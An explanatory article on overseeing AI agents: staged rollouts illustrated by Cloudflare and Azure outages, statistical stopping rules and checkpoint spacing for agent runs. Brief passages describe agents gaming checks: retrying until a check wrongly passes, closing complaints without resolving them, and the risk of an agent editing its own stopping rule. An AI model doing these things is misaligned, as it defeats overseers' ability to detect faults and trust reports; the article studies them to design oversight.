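On 18 November 2025, this gap let a gradual change cause a worldwide outage. According to Cloudflare's (2025) review, engineers were updating permissions on a database one part at a time. Every five minutes, another program queried that database to build a file for detecting automated traffic, then sent the file to every machine on the network. The updated parts of the database returned duplicate entries, which doubled the size of the file. The software that read the file could handle at most 200 entries and failed when it got more.

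The gradual update even made the fault harder to diagnose. When the query ran on an updated part of the database, the network received a bad file and failed. Five minutes later, it might receive a good file and recover. Engineers at first suspected an attack. The errors began at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was back to normal by 14:30.

Only the database change was released in stages, and its effects reached every machine. An agent could cause the same problem by editing one template that 50 other documents use. The size of a stage therefore has to include everything that uses what the agent changes.

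On 5 December 2025, another instant settings change disrupted 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. The company then built Snapstone, a system that releases settings gradually, monitors the results and automatically reverses a change that causes trouble. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. Its software now keeps using the old file, where possible, when it can't read a new one.

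### A cleanup that deleted too much

One failure during that work closely resembles an agent's batch run. Some of Cloudflare's customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces these to other networks so that traffic can reach them. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated task that was supposed to remove the blocks awaiting deletion. The task requested a list of them but left one value in the request blank, so the server returned every block and the task began deleting them all.

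The task started at 17:56 UTC and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, roughly 22 a minute, when an engineer stopped it at 18:46. Because it worked through the list gradually, engineers had time to save the other three-quarters. But it had no required pause for approval. If it had paused after 50 blocks, a little over two minutes in, a reviewer could have seen that the list contained customers who had never asked to leave.

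Cloudflare had tested customers removing their own blocks, but not the task making changes by itself. Restoring the blocks took much longer than deleting them. About 800 were back by around 20:20, but the other 300 or so took until 23:03 because their related settings were missing too. Tuber and Trumic say that Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops changes that happen too fast or too widely.

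### When every check passes: Azure Front Door

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' applications through more than 200 sites worldwide. Unlike Cloudflare, Microsoft already staged changes to customers' settings. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains that each change passed through one or more canary stages and then through expanding groups of sites. At every stage, the system checked error rates and delays and rechecked the earlier stages. When a change had reached every site, the system saved the resulting settings as the "last known good" copy for rollbacks. The whole process took about 5 to 10 minutes.

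Two failures in October 2025 got past this protection in different ways. On 7 October, a software fault produced settings data that some servers could not handle, and the protection system blocked it. Two days later, engineers bypassed the protection while cleaning up the stuck data by hand. The data spread past the canary sites and caused problems mainly in Europe and Africa, where Microsoft puts the effect on availability at about 6% and 16% respectively.

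On 29 October, bad settings spread worldwide even though nobody had bypassed any checks. Each server loaded the new settings, reported success and only later cleared the old ones from memory. The fault was in that delayed cleanup, so every server looked healthy when the system checked it. The system then saved the bad settings as the last known good copy, and after that the servers began to crash.

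Restarting them meant reloading hundreds of thousands of customers' settings, which took about four and a half hours. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* reports that the whole disruption lasted nearly nine hours. It also quotes Microsoft's early explanation that a software defect had let the change bypass the safety checks. In their December account, Tiwari and colleagues say that the checks ran and passed. Their account is more reliable because Microsoft had had more time to investigate.

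Microsoft responded to the delay by adding stages and waiting longer at each one, but it also made the fault appear sooner. Servers now finish all the work on new settings before they report success, so a fault of this kind should show within ten seconds. Early test invoices would likewise reveal faults in the customer records sooner.

Microsoft also made it easier to return to any earlier saved copy, in case the newest one is bad. Manual cleanup now has to go through the same stages as any other change. Microsoft planned a further safeguard called the Food Taster, a separate process on each server that loads new settings first. It handles no customer traffic, so customers aren't affected if the settings crash it.

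These protections delayed customers' changes. Microsoft blocked changes altogether from 29 October to 5 November, and after that each one took about 45 minutes to reach every site. That delay is serious for a customer trying to block an attack or repair a broken website. Microsoft intended to return to nearly the old speed once the Food Taster was in place.

Almost a year later, Azure had problems when paused updates resumed. According to Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026), a temporary restriction had held back operating-system updates to gateways, the machines that connect customers' own networks to Azure. When the restriction expired on 30 September 2026, many updates resumed within a short time. The restarting gateways all requested their settings from regional control services, which an earlier change had slowed down, and the services could not keep up. Customers had trouble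 managing their networks in 33 regions.

Some also lost their connections. Gateways come in groups so that one can work while another restarts, but the system marked restarted gateways as healthy before they had recovered their settings, then restarted the others. Microsoft Azure is now changing the process so that paused updates resume in stages. An agent's user should also resume a plan in stages after a long halt, because conditions may have changed and a backlog of approved actions can do harm if it runs all at once.

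### How far the comparison with agents holds

Some agent tasks suit a canary release very well because they involve many similar items, their results are measurable and their changes are easy to undo. Suppose an online shop has an agent rewrite the descriptions of 10,000 products. The agent could first rewrite 500 chosen at random, and the shop could compare their sales and returns over the following week with those of the other 9,500, which serve as a control group. If the new descriptions do worse, the shop can restore the old ones.

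The control group is useful here because sales also change for other reasons. It would add little to the conversion of customer records, where a reviewer can compare each new record with its original. It can mislead when the groups affect each other. If better descriptions only draw buyers away from the shop's other products, the 500 will look like a success even though total sales haven't changed.

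Staged software releases are a poor model for one-off actions. An agent negotiating an office lease can't sign 5% of it first, and there is no identical second office to leave alone as a control. At best, someone can compare the situation before and after a step.

Vague goals also make failures harder to detect. A web server returns an error code when a request fails, but an agent that misreads a source for a market report still writes a fluent paragraph. Even for software, Davidovič and Beyer found good measures of health "surprisingly rare". Poor measures can also reward the wrong behaviour. If an agent closes customers' complaints without resolving them, the number of open complaints will still fall.

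Actions that affect outsiders, such as sending emails, often can't be undone, but a small first stage still reduces the number of people harmed. A company can also message its own employees first, just as Cloudflare releases software to its own staff first. Artificial tests need care because they can affect outsiders too. Google warns that test traffic sent to a billing system could make it charge real customers' credit cards.

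An agent may respond to a failed check by immediately trying one new approach after another, whereas a rejected software release normally stays the same until engineers change it. If a check wrongly passes a bad attempt 10% of the time, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five independent bad attempts will pass. Retrying carries a similar risk with CAS, which can learn to accept what it first rejected. A limit on the number of attempts, after which a person has to look at what went wrong, would keep an agent from passing just by retrying.

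## Statistical rules for stopping early

If a company checks an agent's results often and halts whenever the latest numbers look bad, it will halt many runs that were going well, because every check is another chance for bad luck to look like a fault. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1940s, first for factory inspection and later for clinical trials, and have developed several stopping rules that limit false alarms.

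### What repeated looks do to a test

An ordinary statistical test produces a p-value, the probability of getting results at least this bad if nothing is wrong. Researchers usually raise the alarm when the p-value is below 5%, which gives a healthy run a 5% chance of a false alarm, but only if they test it once.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, shows that researchers who repeat the test as results accumulate, and stop at the first alarm, get more false alarms. The false-alarm rate rises to 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten, and a false alarm is certain if the number of looks is unlimited.

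The chance of a false alarm grows fairly slowly with the number of checks when each check reuses the earlier data, because a run that looked healthy after 900 records will usually still look healthy after 1,000. If each check tests only the latest stage, the checks are independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm in k checks at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^k, which reaches 40% after ten.

| Looks | False alarms when each look uses all the data so far | False alarms when each look uses only new data | p-value needed at each look to keep the first kind at 5% |
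|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% | 0.75% |

Checking results repeatedly raises the false alarm rate even when the results are plain successes or failures, as an agent's often are. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports that two looks at such data raise the rate above 8% and four raise it to about 11%.

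People tend to check results early whether or not they have a rule for stopping. Pocock describes a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 of which had their results analysed while they were still running. Of the 38 trials for which the question was answered, 22 had no rule for stopping early. Someone watching an agent's error count on a screen also sees results as they come in, and may have no rule for when to stop the agent.

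The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence at every look, as in the table's last column. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with explaining this remedy to doctors in a two-page note. Most trial statisticians didn't settle on strict rules until the late 1990s or later, partly because interim data were hard to collect and analyse in the 1970s.

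### Wald's test: a decision after every action

In 1945 Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a decision after every result. To use it on an agent, a company picks an acceptable failure rate, p₀, and an unacceptable one, p₁. It also picks α, the share of acceptable runs it is willing to halt by mistake, and β, the share of unacceptable runs it is willing to miss.

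The test keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each result changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is under p₁ than under p₀:

- After a failure, add ln(p₁/p₀).
- After a success, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative.

The company halts the run if the score rises to ln((1 − β)/α) and clears it if the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). If the score is between these thresholds, the agent takes another action. Clearing a run means the company has enough evidence to stop testing and let the remaining actions proceed.

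If a 1% failure rate is acceptable, a 5% failure rate is unacceptable, and the test is allowed 5% false alarms and 10% misses, then each failure adds 1.61 to a running score and each success subtracts 0.041. The run halts when the score reaches 2.89 and is cleared when it falls to −2.25.

One failure never halts this run, but two do if both come within the first nine actions, since 2 × 1.61 − 7 × 0.041 = 2.93. A third failure halts the run if it comes by action 49, and a fourth if it comes by action 90. With no failures, the run clears after 55 actions. A single failure delays clearance to action 95, because it takes 39 successes to cancel it.

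Working through the possible sequences of results shows that the test halts about 3% of runs whose true failure rate is 1%. This is below the 5% limit it was designed to meet, because a failure usually carries the score well past the upper bound. The test misses about 10% of runs whose true failure rate is 5%. It takes 85 actions on average to decide about a run with a 1% failure rate and 71 for a run with a 5% rate. A test that decides once, after a fixed number of results, would need 132 to meet the same targets. If a script fails on 20% of records, the test stops it after about 12 records on average, by which time it has damaged two or three.

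Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average than this one, whether the true rate is p₀ or p₁. The proof assumes that each result is independent of the others and that the failure rate stays constant, and it covers only the two chosen rates. If the true rate is about 2.5%, the evidence for each side nearly balances and the test takes more than 100 actions on average, so companies should set a maximum number of actions in advance. The proof is about the number of observations, which is a good measure of harm only if every action can do about the same damage.

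Developers have begun to use Wald's test on agents before release. An agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same instructions, so a developer has to repeat each test many times to learn whether a new version is worse. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 attempts per scenario, at $5 to $15 each for complex work with the most capable models. In experiments with five models, Wald's test cut the number of attempts by 78%. Bhardwaj gives 50% as the usual saving, but larger savings are possible when an agent's success rate is clearly above or below both rates being compared. These experiments used test runs, where a failure costs money but harms nobody, whereas each extra observation during live work can do damage.

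### A few planned looks: rules from clinical trials

If a person has to review the results, it is impractical to decide after every action whether to stop. Clinical trials have the same problem, so they use group-sequential designs, which plan a small number of interim analyses and set a stopping threshold for each.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, compare the three best-known sets of thresholds. Pocock's uses the same one at every look. Peto's is very strict until the last look. O'Brien and Fleming's starts even stricter and relaxes gradually, following a formula given in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*. With five equally spaced looks, a trial stops if the p-value falls below these levels:

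| Look | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 5% | 4.1% |

The choice of stopping rule can change the conclusion. Pocock describes a lymphoma trial in which 23 of 67 patients responded to one drug combination and 31 of 59 to another. At the fifth look the p-value was 3.9%, which was inconclusive under Pocock's rule but would have been just significant under O'Brien and Fleming's. Either rule limits the false alarm rate to 5%, but only if researchers choose it before they see the results.

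O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds suit decisions about stopping a trial because a drug works, since early results are unstable and stopping too soon could mislead doctors treating later patients. They are much less suitable for deciding whether to stop because of harm. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, the protocol for a trial of chloroquine and two other treatments, therefore uses different thresholds for each purpose. A quarter of the way through, stopping for benefit requires a result that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 trials, while the threshold for harm is about once in 110.

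Checkpoints in an agent's plan are mostly meant to catch harm, so a threshold that stays the same at every checkpoint, like Pocock's, is usually the better choice. O'Brien and Fleming's rule sets a much higher bar at early checkpoints, so a company using it would let an early fault continue unless the evidence was overwhelming.

#### Spending a budget of false alarms

Equally spaced looks don't fit a run whose stages grow tenfold. A more flexible method, alpha spending, lets the company divide its 5% allowance for false alarms among the looks as it likes. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* compares the 5% to $5 in a bank account. Researchers might spend $1 at each of three early looks and keep $2 for the last.

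This helps with the customer records. If the check wrongly flags 1% of healthy records, halting at the first flag would stop most faultless runs. Suppose the company instead halts the run at two flags in the first 10 records, five in the first 110, or 18 in the first 1,110. A faultless run has about a 0.4% chance of reaching the first limit, 0.5% for the second and 3.5% for the third, so fewer than 5% of faultless runs will halt. If the script has a fault that damages 5% of records, and the check recognises the damage, the run will halt by the second checkpoint nearly 80% of the time.

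However, counting flags is a fallback. If a reviewer can open two flagged records and see that the phone numbers are missing, the company doesn't need a statistical test to know that something is wrong.

#### How many looks are enough

Pocock's calculations suggest that a few looks at the data provide most of the benefit. When one treatment really is better by the amount the trial was designed to detect, planning two looks instead of one cuts the average number of patients by 22%. Five looks cut it by 31% and twenty by 33%. Checking the results after every pair of patients is no better than checking five times. Frequent looks mainly help to catch very large differences sooner.

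That exception matters for agents because the faults a company most wants to catch are often large. It supports the stages of increasing size described earlier, which put most of the looks near the start.

Trials also stop for futility, when they are unlikely to find a benefit even if they continue. Ciolino and colleagues describe a stroke trial of intensive glucose control that stopped after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. About 21% did well with the intensive treatment and 22% without it. Researchers often consider stopping when the chance of eventual success falls below 10% or 20%. An agent that searches a thousand files without finding anything useful may be worth halting for the same reason, even though it is doing no damage.

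#### Keeping the rule fixed

A stopping rule limits false alarms only while people follow it, and it is tempting to remove a rule that blocks work. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) simulates AI analysts that judge online experiments and are repeatedly revised. The developer turned on a correction for checking results repeatedly, then turned it off after a performance report showed far fewer product launches. Versions that checked results daily without the correction exceeded the 5% limit on false positives.

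In an experiment on a new product feature, a false positive can lead a company to launch a useless feature. A company monitoring an agent for harm may similarly be tempted to loosen the stopping threshold until the run can finish. An agent that gets credit for finishing a task therefore shouldn't be able to edit its own stopping rule.

### Why early stops exaggerate

A run that halts early will usually look worse than it is. Results depend partly on luck, and a stopping rule stops the run when luck and any real fault together make the results look worst.

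When Wald's test halts a run early, the damage rate among the records checked tends to be higher than the script's true rate. If a script damages 5% of records, about 7% of its runs will halt because it damages two of the first nine. The rate calculated from those records will be at least 22%, which might lead someone to expect 2,200 damaged records out of 10,000 when the real number would have been about 500. Runs that clear early have the opposite bias, since a script that damages 1% of records can easily pass 55 in a row and appear perfect.

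In clinical trials, the same selection inflates estimates of a treatment's effect when researchers test too early, according to *SNOOP* (2006), which presents a program for teaching researchers about this problem. Ciolino and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated trial of two equally good treatments. After 143 patients in each group, one treatment appeared to be ahead by 11 percentage points, with a p-value of 4.2%. By the end, the lead had fallen to 4.5 points and was no longer significant.

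A real trial's estimated effect doesn't have to shrink in this way. A Brazilian trial of surgery to remove blood clots after a stroke stopped for benefit when 174 of its planned 690 patients had completed 90 days of follow-up. The treatment had raised the odds of a better outcome by a factor of 2.24. Including another 47 patients who had already joined increased the factor to 2.28, but 47 patients are too few to show what the full trial would have found.

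After a halt, a company should inspect the affected records to find out how bad the fault is, because the rate that triggered the halt is good enough for deciding to stop but is a poor estimate of the total damage.

### Betting that something is wrong

Group-sequential designs need a plan for when to look at the data. Newer methods based on e-processes allow a look at any time, for any reason, while still controlling false alarms. They are easiest to understand as a game of chance.

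A hypothetical player starts with $1 and bets before each of an agent's actions that it will fail. The claim under test is that the agent fails at most 1% of the time, so the bets pay 99 to 1, which is fair if the claim is true. The player stakes about 4% of the money each time, so it grows fivefold after a failure and shrinks by 4% after a success.

If the agent succeeds three times, the player has $0.88. A failure on the fourth action raises this to $4.42. Two more successes reduce it to $4.07, and a failure on the seventh action raises it to $20.34. A player who has turned $1 into more than $20 has good reason to doubt that the odds were fair.

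If the claim is true, the chance that the money ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c, a result known as Ville's inequality. A company that halts at $20 will therefore halt at most 5% of acceptable runs, however often it checks. If a player could reach $20 more than 5% of the time and quit there, they would end with more than the starting $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

An e-process is any running total that, like this money, can't go below zero, starts at no more than 1 on average, and, if the claim is true, still averages at most 1 at any stopping time. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, show that the ratio in Wald's test is an e-process. The bets above reproduce that ratio, because multiplying the money by five adds 1.61 to its logarithm. Unlike Wald's test, the bets have no lower bound for stopping, so the company can keep watching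 for as long as the agent works.

This bet is slow to detect a problem when the agent works well for hours and then starts failing. After 200 successes in a row, the player has less than a tenth of a cent and would need seven straight failures to reach $20.

One remedy is for the player to set aside 10 cents initially and start betting it when a new stage begins. The player can do this because a weighted average of several e-processes is also an e-process, as Polson and colleagues show. Four quick failures would then be enough, though detection is slightly slower at first because the player is betting less money.

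The method also allows people to choose what to check next based on what they have already found. Reviewers who have found one bad foreign address will look at more foreign addresses, which breaks the assumptions of an ordinary test. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use betting for audits of this kind, where an auditor looks for groups of cases that an AI system handles badly. They test the claim that the system meets a minimum standard in every group above a certain size. The auditor sometimes reached a valid conclusion after only 20 cases. But passing such an audit shows that the system meets the standard only if the auditor would have found a weak group had there been one.

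Engineers also use betting for routine work. *AdapBench* (2026) applies it to tests of software speed, which often run for a fixed time even after the answer is clear. The test reports a change once the evidence indicates that speed has changed by more than 3% in either direction. The bets can also use a monitor's scores instead of plain successes and failures.

### Netflix's canary test

Netflix's use of these ideas in production is among the best documented. Its engineers used to compare a canary with a control group using ordinary statistical tests, which they often ran repeatedly to catch problems early. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the sequential tests that replaced them, which engineers can safely check after every new measurement.

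The new test compares the whole range of measurements, while many older tests compare only averages. One measurement is the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. A new version could leave the average delay unchanged but make a few people wait much longer, and Netflix most wants to avoid these long waits.

For each group, the test estimates what share of delays are shorter than one second, two seconds and so on. It draws a band of uncertainty around each group's estimates and raises an alarm when the two bands no longer overlap at some delay length. The bands are wide enough to remain valid throughout the test, so if the two versions are the same, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the engineers choose, such as 1%.

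A test that lets engineers check results repeatedly is somewhat less sensitive than one they run only once. Under the formulas that Lindon and colleagues give, with a 1% limit and 1,000 measurements per group, its bands are about 1.7 times as wide, and it would take about three times as much data to make them equally narrow.

The test was still fast. In one canary, a new version made films slower to start, and the test detected the slowdown after about 65 seconds. The typical delay had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped films from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the old method would have taken at least 30 minutes in each case. Most of the gain in speed probably came from being able to check the results early, since both services produced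 a lot of data every second.

A set of 100 simulations compared two identical versions after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 pairs. One ordinary test raised false alarms in 64 of the simulations and another in 57, which fits Pocock's figure of 53% for 1,000 looks. The sequential test raised none.

Two successful catches don't show how many faults the system missed in regular use or how often it halted a good release. The simulations are strong evidence about false alarms, but they used artificial data whose behaviour never changed. The test can also end without an alarm. Engineers decide in advance how large a difference they can ignore, and the test ends once it can rule out anything larger.

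### When these rules are the wrong tool

#### One failure is already too many

Wald's test, with the numbers used above, always lets the agent continue after its first failure. That makes sense if the failure is a misspelled street name, but not if the agent sent a medical history to a stranger. If no failure is acceptable, p₀ is zero and ln(p₁/p₀) is infinite, so the test halts the run at the first failure, a rule that could be set without statistics.

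Even that rule allows one failure, so actions that could do serious harm still need an approval gate.

#### The actions depend on each other

The tests above treat each result as independent evidence. But if an agent sends 50 emails from one faulty template, the 50 failures come from a single mistake. Similarly, 50 successes on nearly identical records are only slightly stronger evidence than one success.

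Failures that occur together can cause many more false alarms. Suppose an agent fails on an acceptable 1% of actions, but its failures always come in pairs because each problem affects two neighbouring records. Wald's test will halt about 10% of such runs, even with its false-alarm limit set at 5%. Counting each template, customer or batch as one result helps, though it leaves fewer results to learn from. If a plan's steps all differ, there may be no meaningful failure rate to test.

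#### Conditions change

A failure rate may also drift during a run, as an agent moves to harder records or a shared system becomes busier. A control group removes much of this problem. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) describes a sequential test for software canaries that relies on a control group.

If the canary gets 5% of the traffic and the new version is no worse than the old one, the next error has a 5% chance of coming from the canary, whether the service is busy or quiet. The test therefore requires only the group each event came from. At a large streaming company, the test took less than a second to detect a bug affecting about 60% of devices. In a separate experiment on the company's sign-up pages, a method that assumed constant sign-up rates produced contradictory estimates, but one that assumed only a constant ratio between the two pages'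 rates worked.

Many agent runs have no control group. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points to newer sequential methods that monitor data for changes, including one that raises an alarm only when a change worsens performance. Delayed results make this harder because a new version can change both the outcomes and when they appear. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, advise against declaring a permanent winner when conditions vary. Their method estimates the difference up to the present without guaranteeing that it will continue, so an agent run that passed a test on earlier records may need another test as new records arrive.

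#### The danger is a miss

A limit on false alarms does not limit how many faults go undetected. A player who never bets keeps $1 forever and so never raises a false alarm, but also never detects a fault. Polson and colleagues make the same distinction between a valid test and an efficient one, and Ville's inequality guarantees only validity.

Wald's test limits misses only for failure rates at or above the one the company called unacceptable. In the example above, a script that damages 3% of records, three times the acceptable rate, would still pass more than 40% of the time.

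Making false alarms rarer also allows more damage before the run stops. If the company lowers its limit on false alarms from 5% to 1%, the upper bound rises from 2.89 to 4.50. Two early failures are then not enough, and the run stops only after the agent damages a third record.

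## Multi-step plans: where to put the checkpoints

Statistical stopping rules depend on counting a lot of similar results, which many plans don't produce. An agent that orders parts for a factory might check the stock, work out quantities, find suppliers, compare quotes, fill in an order and pay, each only once. A checkpoint in such a plan has to catch a mistake before later steps build on it.

### How errors compound

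Suppose a plan has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and a single wrong step spoils the result, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 99% per step, the ten-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step plan succeeds only about 37% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. The data came from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 technical tasks and timed people doing the same work. Ord's model fitted the results about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. On this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter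 of two-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the chance of success. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of less than a minute.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, found that the tasks agents could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. A constant failure rate predicts a ratio of about three. In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's results. In Hamilton's fits, every agent's failure rate fell as the task went on. If that is right, the early steps are the riskiest and most checks belong near the start.

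However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like these can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10% chance in each minute of a hard one, and half the tasks are of each kind. In the first minute, it fails on 5.5% of them. After half an hour, it has already failed nearly all the hard tasks, so the failure rate among the tasks still running is about 1.5% per minute, although no task has become safer. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

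Zhao also had two reasoning models work through chains of simple sums. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in only 72% when the same 24 steps began a chain of 48. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, had an even larger gap on longer chains. Within the long chains, errors also came faster in the second half than in the first. Much of the difference between short and long chains seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

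The models were doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But error rates measured on short tasks probably understate the rate on long plans, and splitting a long job into shorter pieces may prevent some errors as well as expose them sooner. A company can reasonably assume a constant error rate until it has measured where in a plan its own agent goes wrong.

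### How far apart to put the checks

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, a check takes c seconds, and redoing a step takes r seconds. Checking after every n steps then adds an average of c/n seconds per step.

When e is small, the chance of an error somewhere in the n steps is about ne. On average the error falls halfway through, so the agent has to redo about n/2 steps, which takes rn/2 seconds. Multiplying by the chance of an error and dividing by n gives ern/2 seconds of redoing per step. The extra time per step is therefore

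c/n + ern/2

The first part shrinks as checks become rarer and the second part grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

n = √(2c/(er))

With a 30-second check, 10-second steps and a 5% error rate per step, the best interval between checks is about 11 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the best interval is about 35 steps. The interval grows with the square root of reliability, so making an agent ten times as reliable only makes the interval about three times as long. Checks should be more frequent when steps are slow. If each step takes two minutes to redo, the best interval at a 5% error rate falls to about three steps.

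The formula is an approximation. The table below comes from an exact calculation for a long plan. That calculation allows for a redone step failing again and includes the 10 seconds each step takes regardless.

| Steps between checks | Average seconds per finished step, 5% error rate | Average seconds per finished step, 0.5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1 | 40.2 |
| 5 | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 13.4 |
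| 20 | 18.9 | 12.1 |
| 40 | 26.0 | 11.9 |
| 80 | 44.4 | 12.6 |

At a 5% error rate, checking every 5 to 20 steps takes at most about 11% longer than the best interval, so a rough guess at the error rate is good enough. But checking every step more than doubles the time, and so does letting an unreliable agent run for 80 steps.

Computer scientists have used the same formula for decades to decide how often a long computation should save a copy of its state in case the machine crashes. In 1974 John Young calculated that the best interval between saves is the square root of (2 × the time one save takes × the average time between crashes). John Daly refined the formula in 2006 for machines that crash often. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, and an agent's unnoticed mistake spoils the work between the mistake and the next check. The average loss in both cases is about half an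 interval, so the two problems have the same solution.

The rule leaves out the time needed to find the faulty step. If a reviewer inspects the steps one at a time, starting from the last check and taking d seconds each, r in the formula becomes r + d. Ten seconds of inspection per step would shorten the interval from 11 steps to about eight.

### When the steps differ

A single error rate suits a plan whose steps are similar. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets each step have its own success rate and costs.

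They began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most first *confirmed* whether the final result looked right. If it didn't, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning, *corrected* the first wrong one with new instructions, and waited while the agent *redid* everything from there.

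The method puts a time on each part of this routine. Suppose the reviewer has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the plan is the sum of:

- the time to confirm the state after step j;
- the chance that steps i + 1 to j are all correct, times the expected time to finish from j;
- for each step m that could be the first wrong one, the chance that it is, times the cost of that error. The cost consists of inspecting steps i + 1 to m, correcting step m, redoing steps m to j, and then finishing the plan from step m − 1, the last one known to be right.

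This definition is recursive, because the time to finish from one point depends on the time to finish from others. There is always a check at the end, so a program can solve it by working backwards from the last step. At each step, it finds the best place for the next check, then moves back one.

In an example that Zhou and colleagues give, the last two steps of a five-step plan each succeed 85% of the time, and confirming, inspecting or redoing a step costs one unit. Correction time drops out because every error needs correcting whenever it comes to light. Write V4 for the expected cost of finishing once step 4 is verified. The reviewer pays one unit to confirm step 5. There is a 15% chance that it is wrong, which costs one unit to inspect, one to redo, and V4 again:

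V4 = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V4), so V4 = 1.53

Now go back to the point where only step 3 is verified. If the reviewer skips the check after step 4, an error in step 4 (probability 15%) costs one inspection and two redone steps. An error in step 5 alone (probability 0.85 × 0.15, or 12.75%) costs two inspections and one redone step:

V3 = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + V3) + 0.1275 × (3 + V4), so V3 = 2.39

Adding a check after step 4 gives

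1 + 0.85 × V4 + 0.15 × (2 + V3) = 2.96

Skipping the check takes less work, about 2.4 units against 3.0, because an error in step 4 wastes only one extra unit of work on step 5. If step 5 took ten units to redo, checking would take less work by the same calculation, about 4.6 units against 5.4. A check is therefore most useful just before a step that takes a lot of work.

One way to update the success rates as evidence comes in is to treat a benchmark result as a small number of past trials and add each new success or failure to the count. An agent that starts with the equivalent of nine successes and one failure has an estimated error rate of 10%. After 20 more successes, the estimate falls to 3.3%. With the same 30-second checks and 10-second steps, the spacing rule would then lengthen the interval between checks from about 8 steps to 13.

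### Testing the schedule on 48 people

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people from a university community supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking video game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, with assumed success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step. The researchers planted errors copied from real agent failures, at the same point in both versions of a task.

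The intermediate checks cut the average time for a task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. People spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation was 38% quicker because it covered fewer steps, and the agents had less work to redo. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle. When it went wrong late, they added 4.5%, because the earlier checks had found nothing. An agent is most likely to misunderstand the goal at the start, so an early check would be sensible even if errors were equally likely at every stage.

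All the paired tasks contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had no errors, and the extra checks would only have added time. Other runs would have had several errors, so it is unclear how the saving would change in ordinary use. With a much more reliable agent, most runs would have no errors and the saving would shrink. The study is good evidence that some intermediate checks are better than none when errors are common. But participants never tried a simpler schedule, such as a check every four steps, so it is not evidence that the calculated positions are better than evenly spaced ones.

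The method also assumes that reviewers can recognize mistakes, which they sometimes can't. In the earlier study with eight people, an agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport, and participants found it hard to say whether this was a mistake. Reviewers also misjudge which tasks need checking. Many participants thought a shopping cart hardly needed checking, although agents often got the cart wrong.

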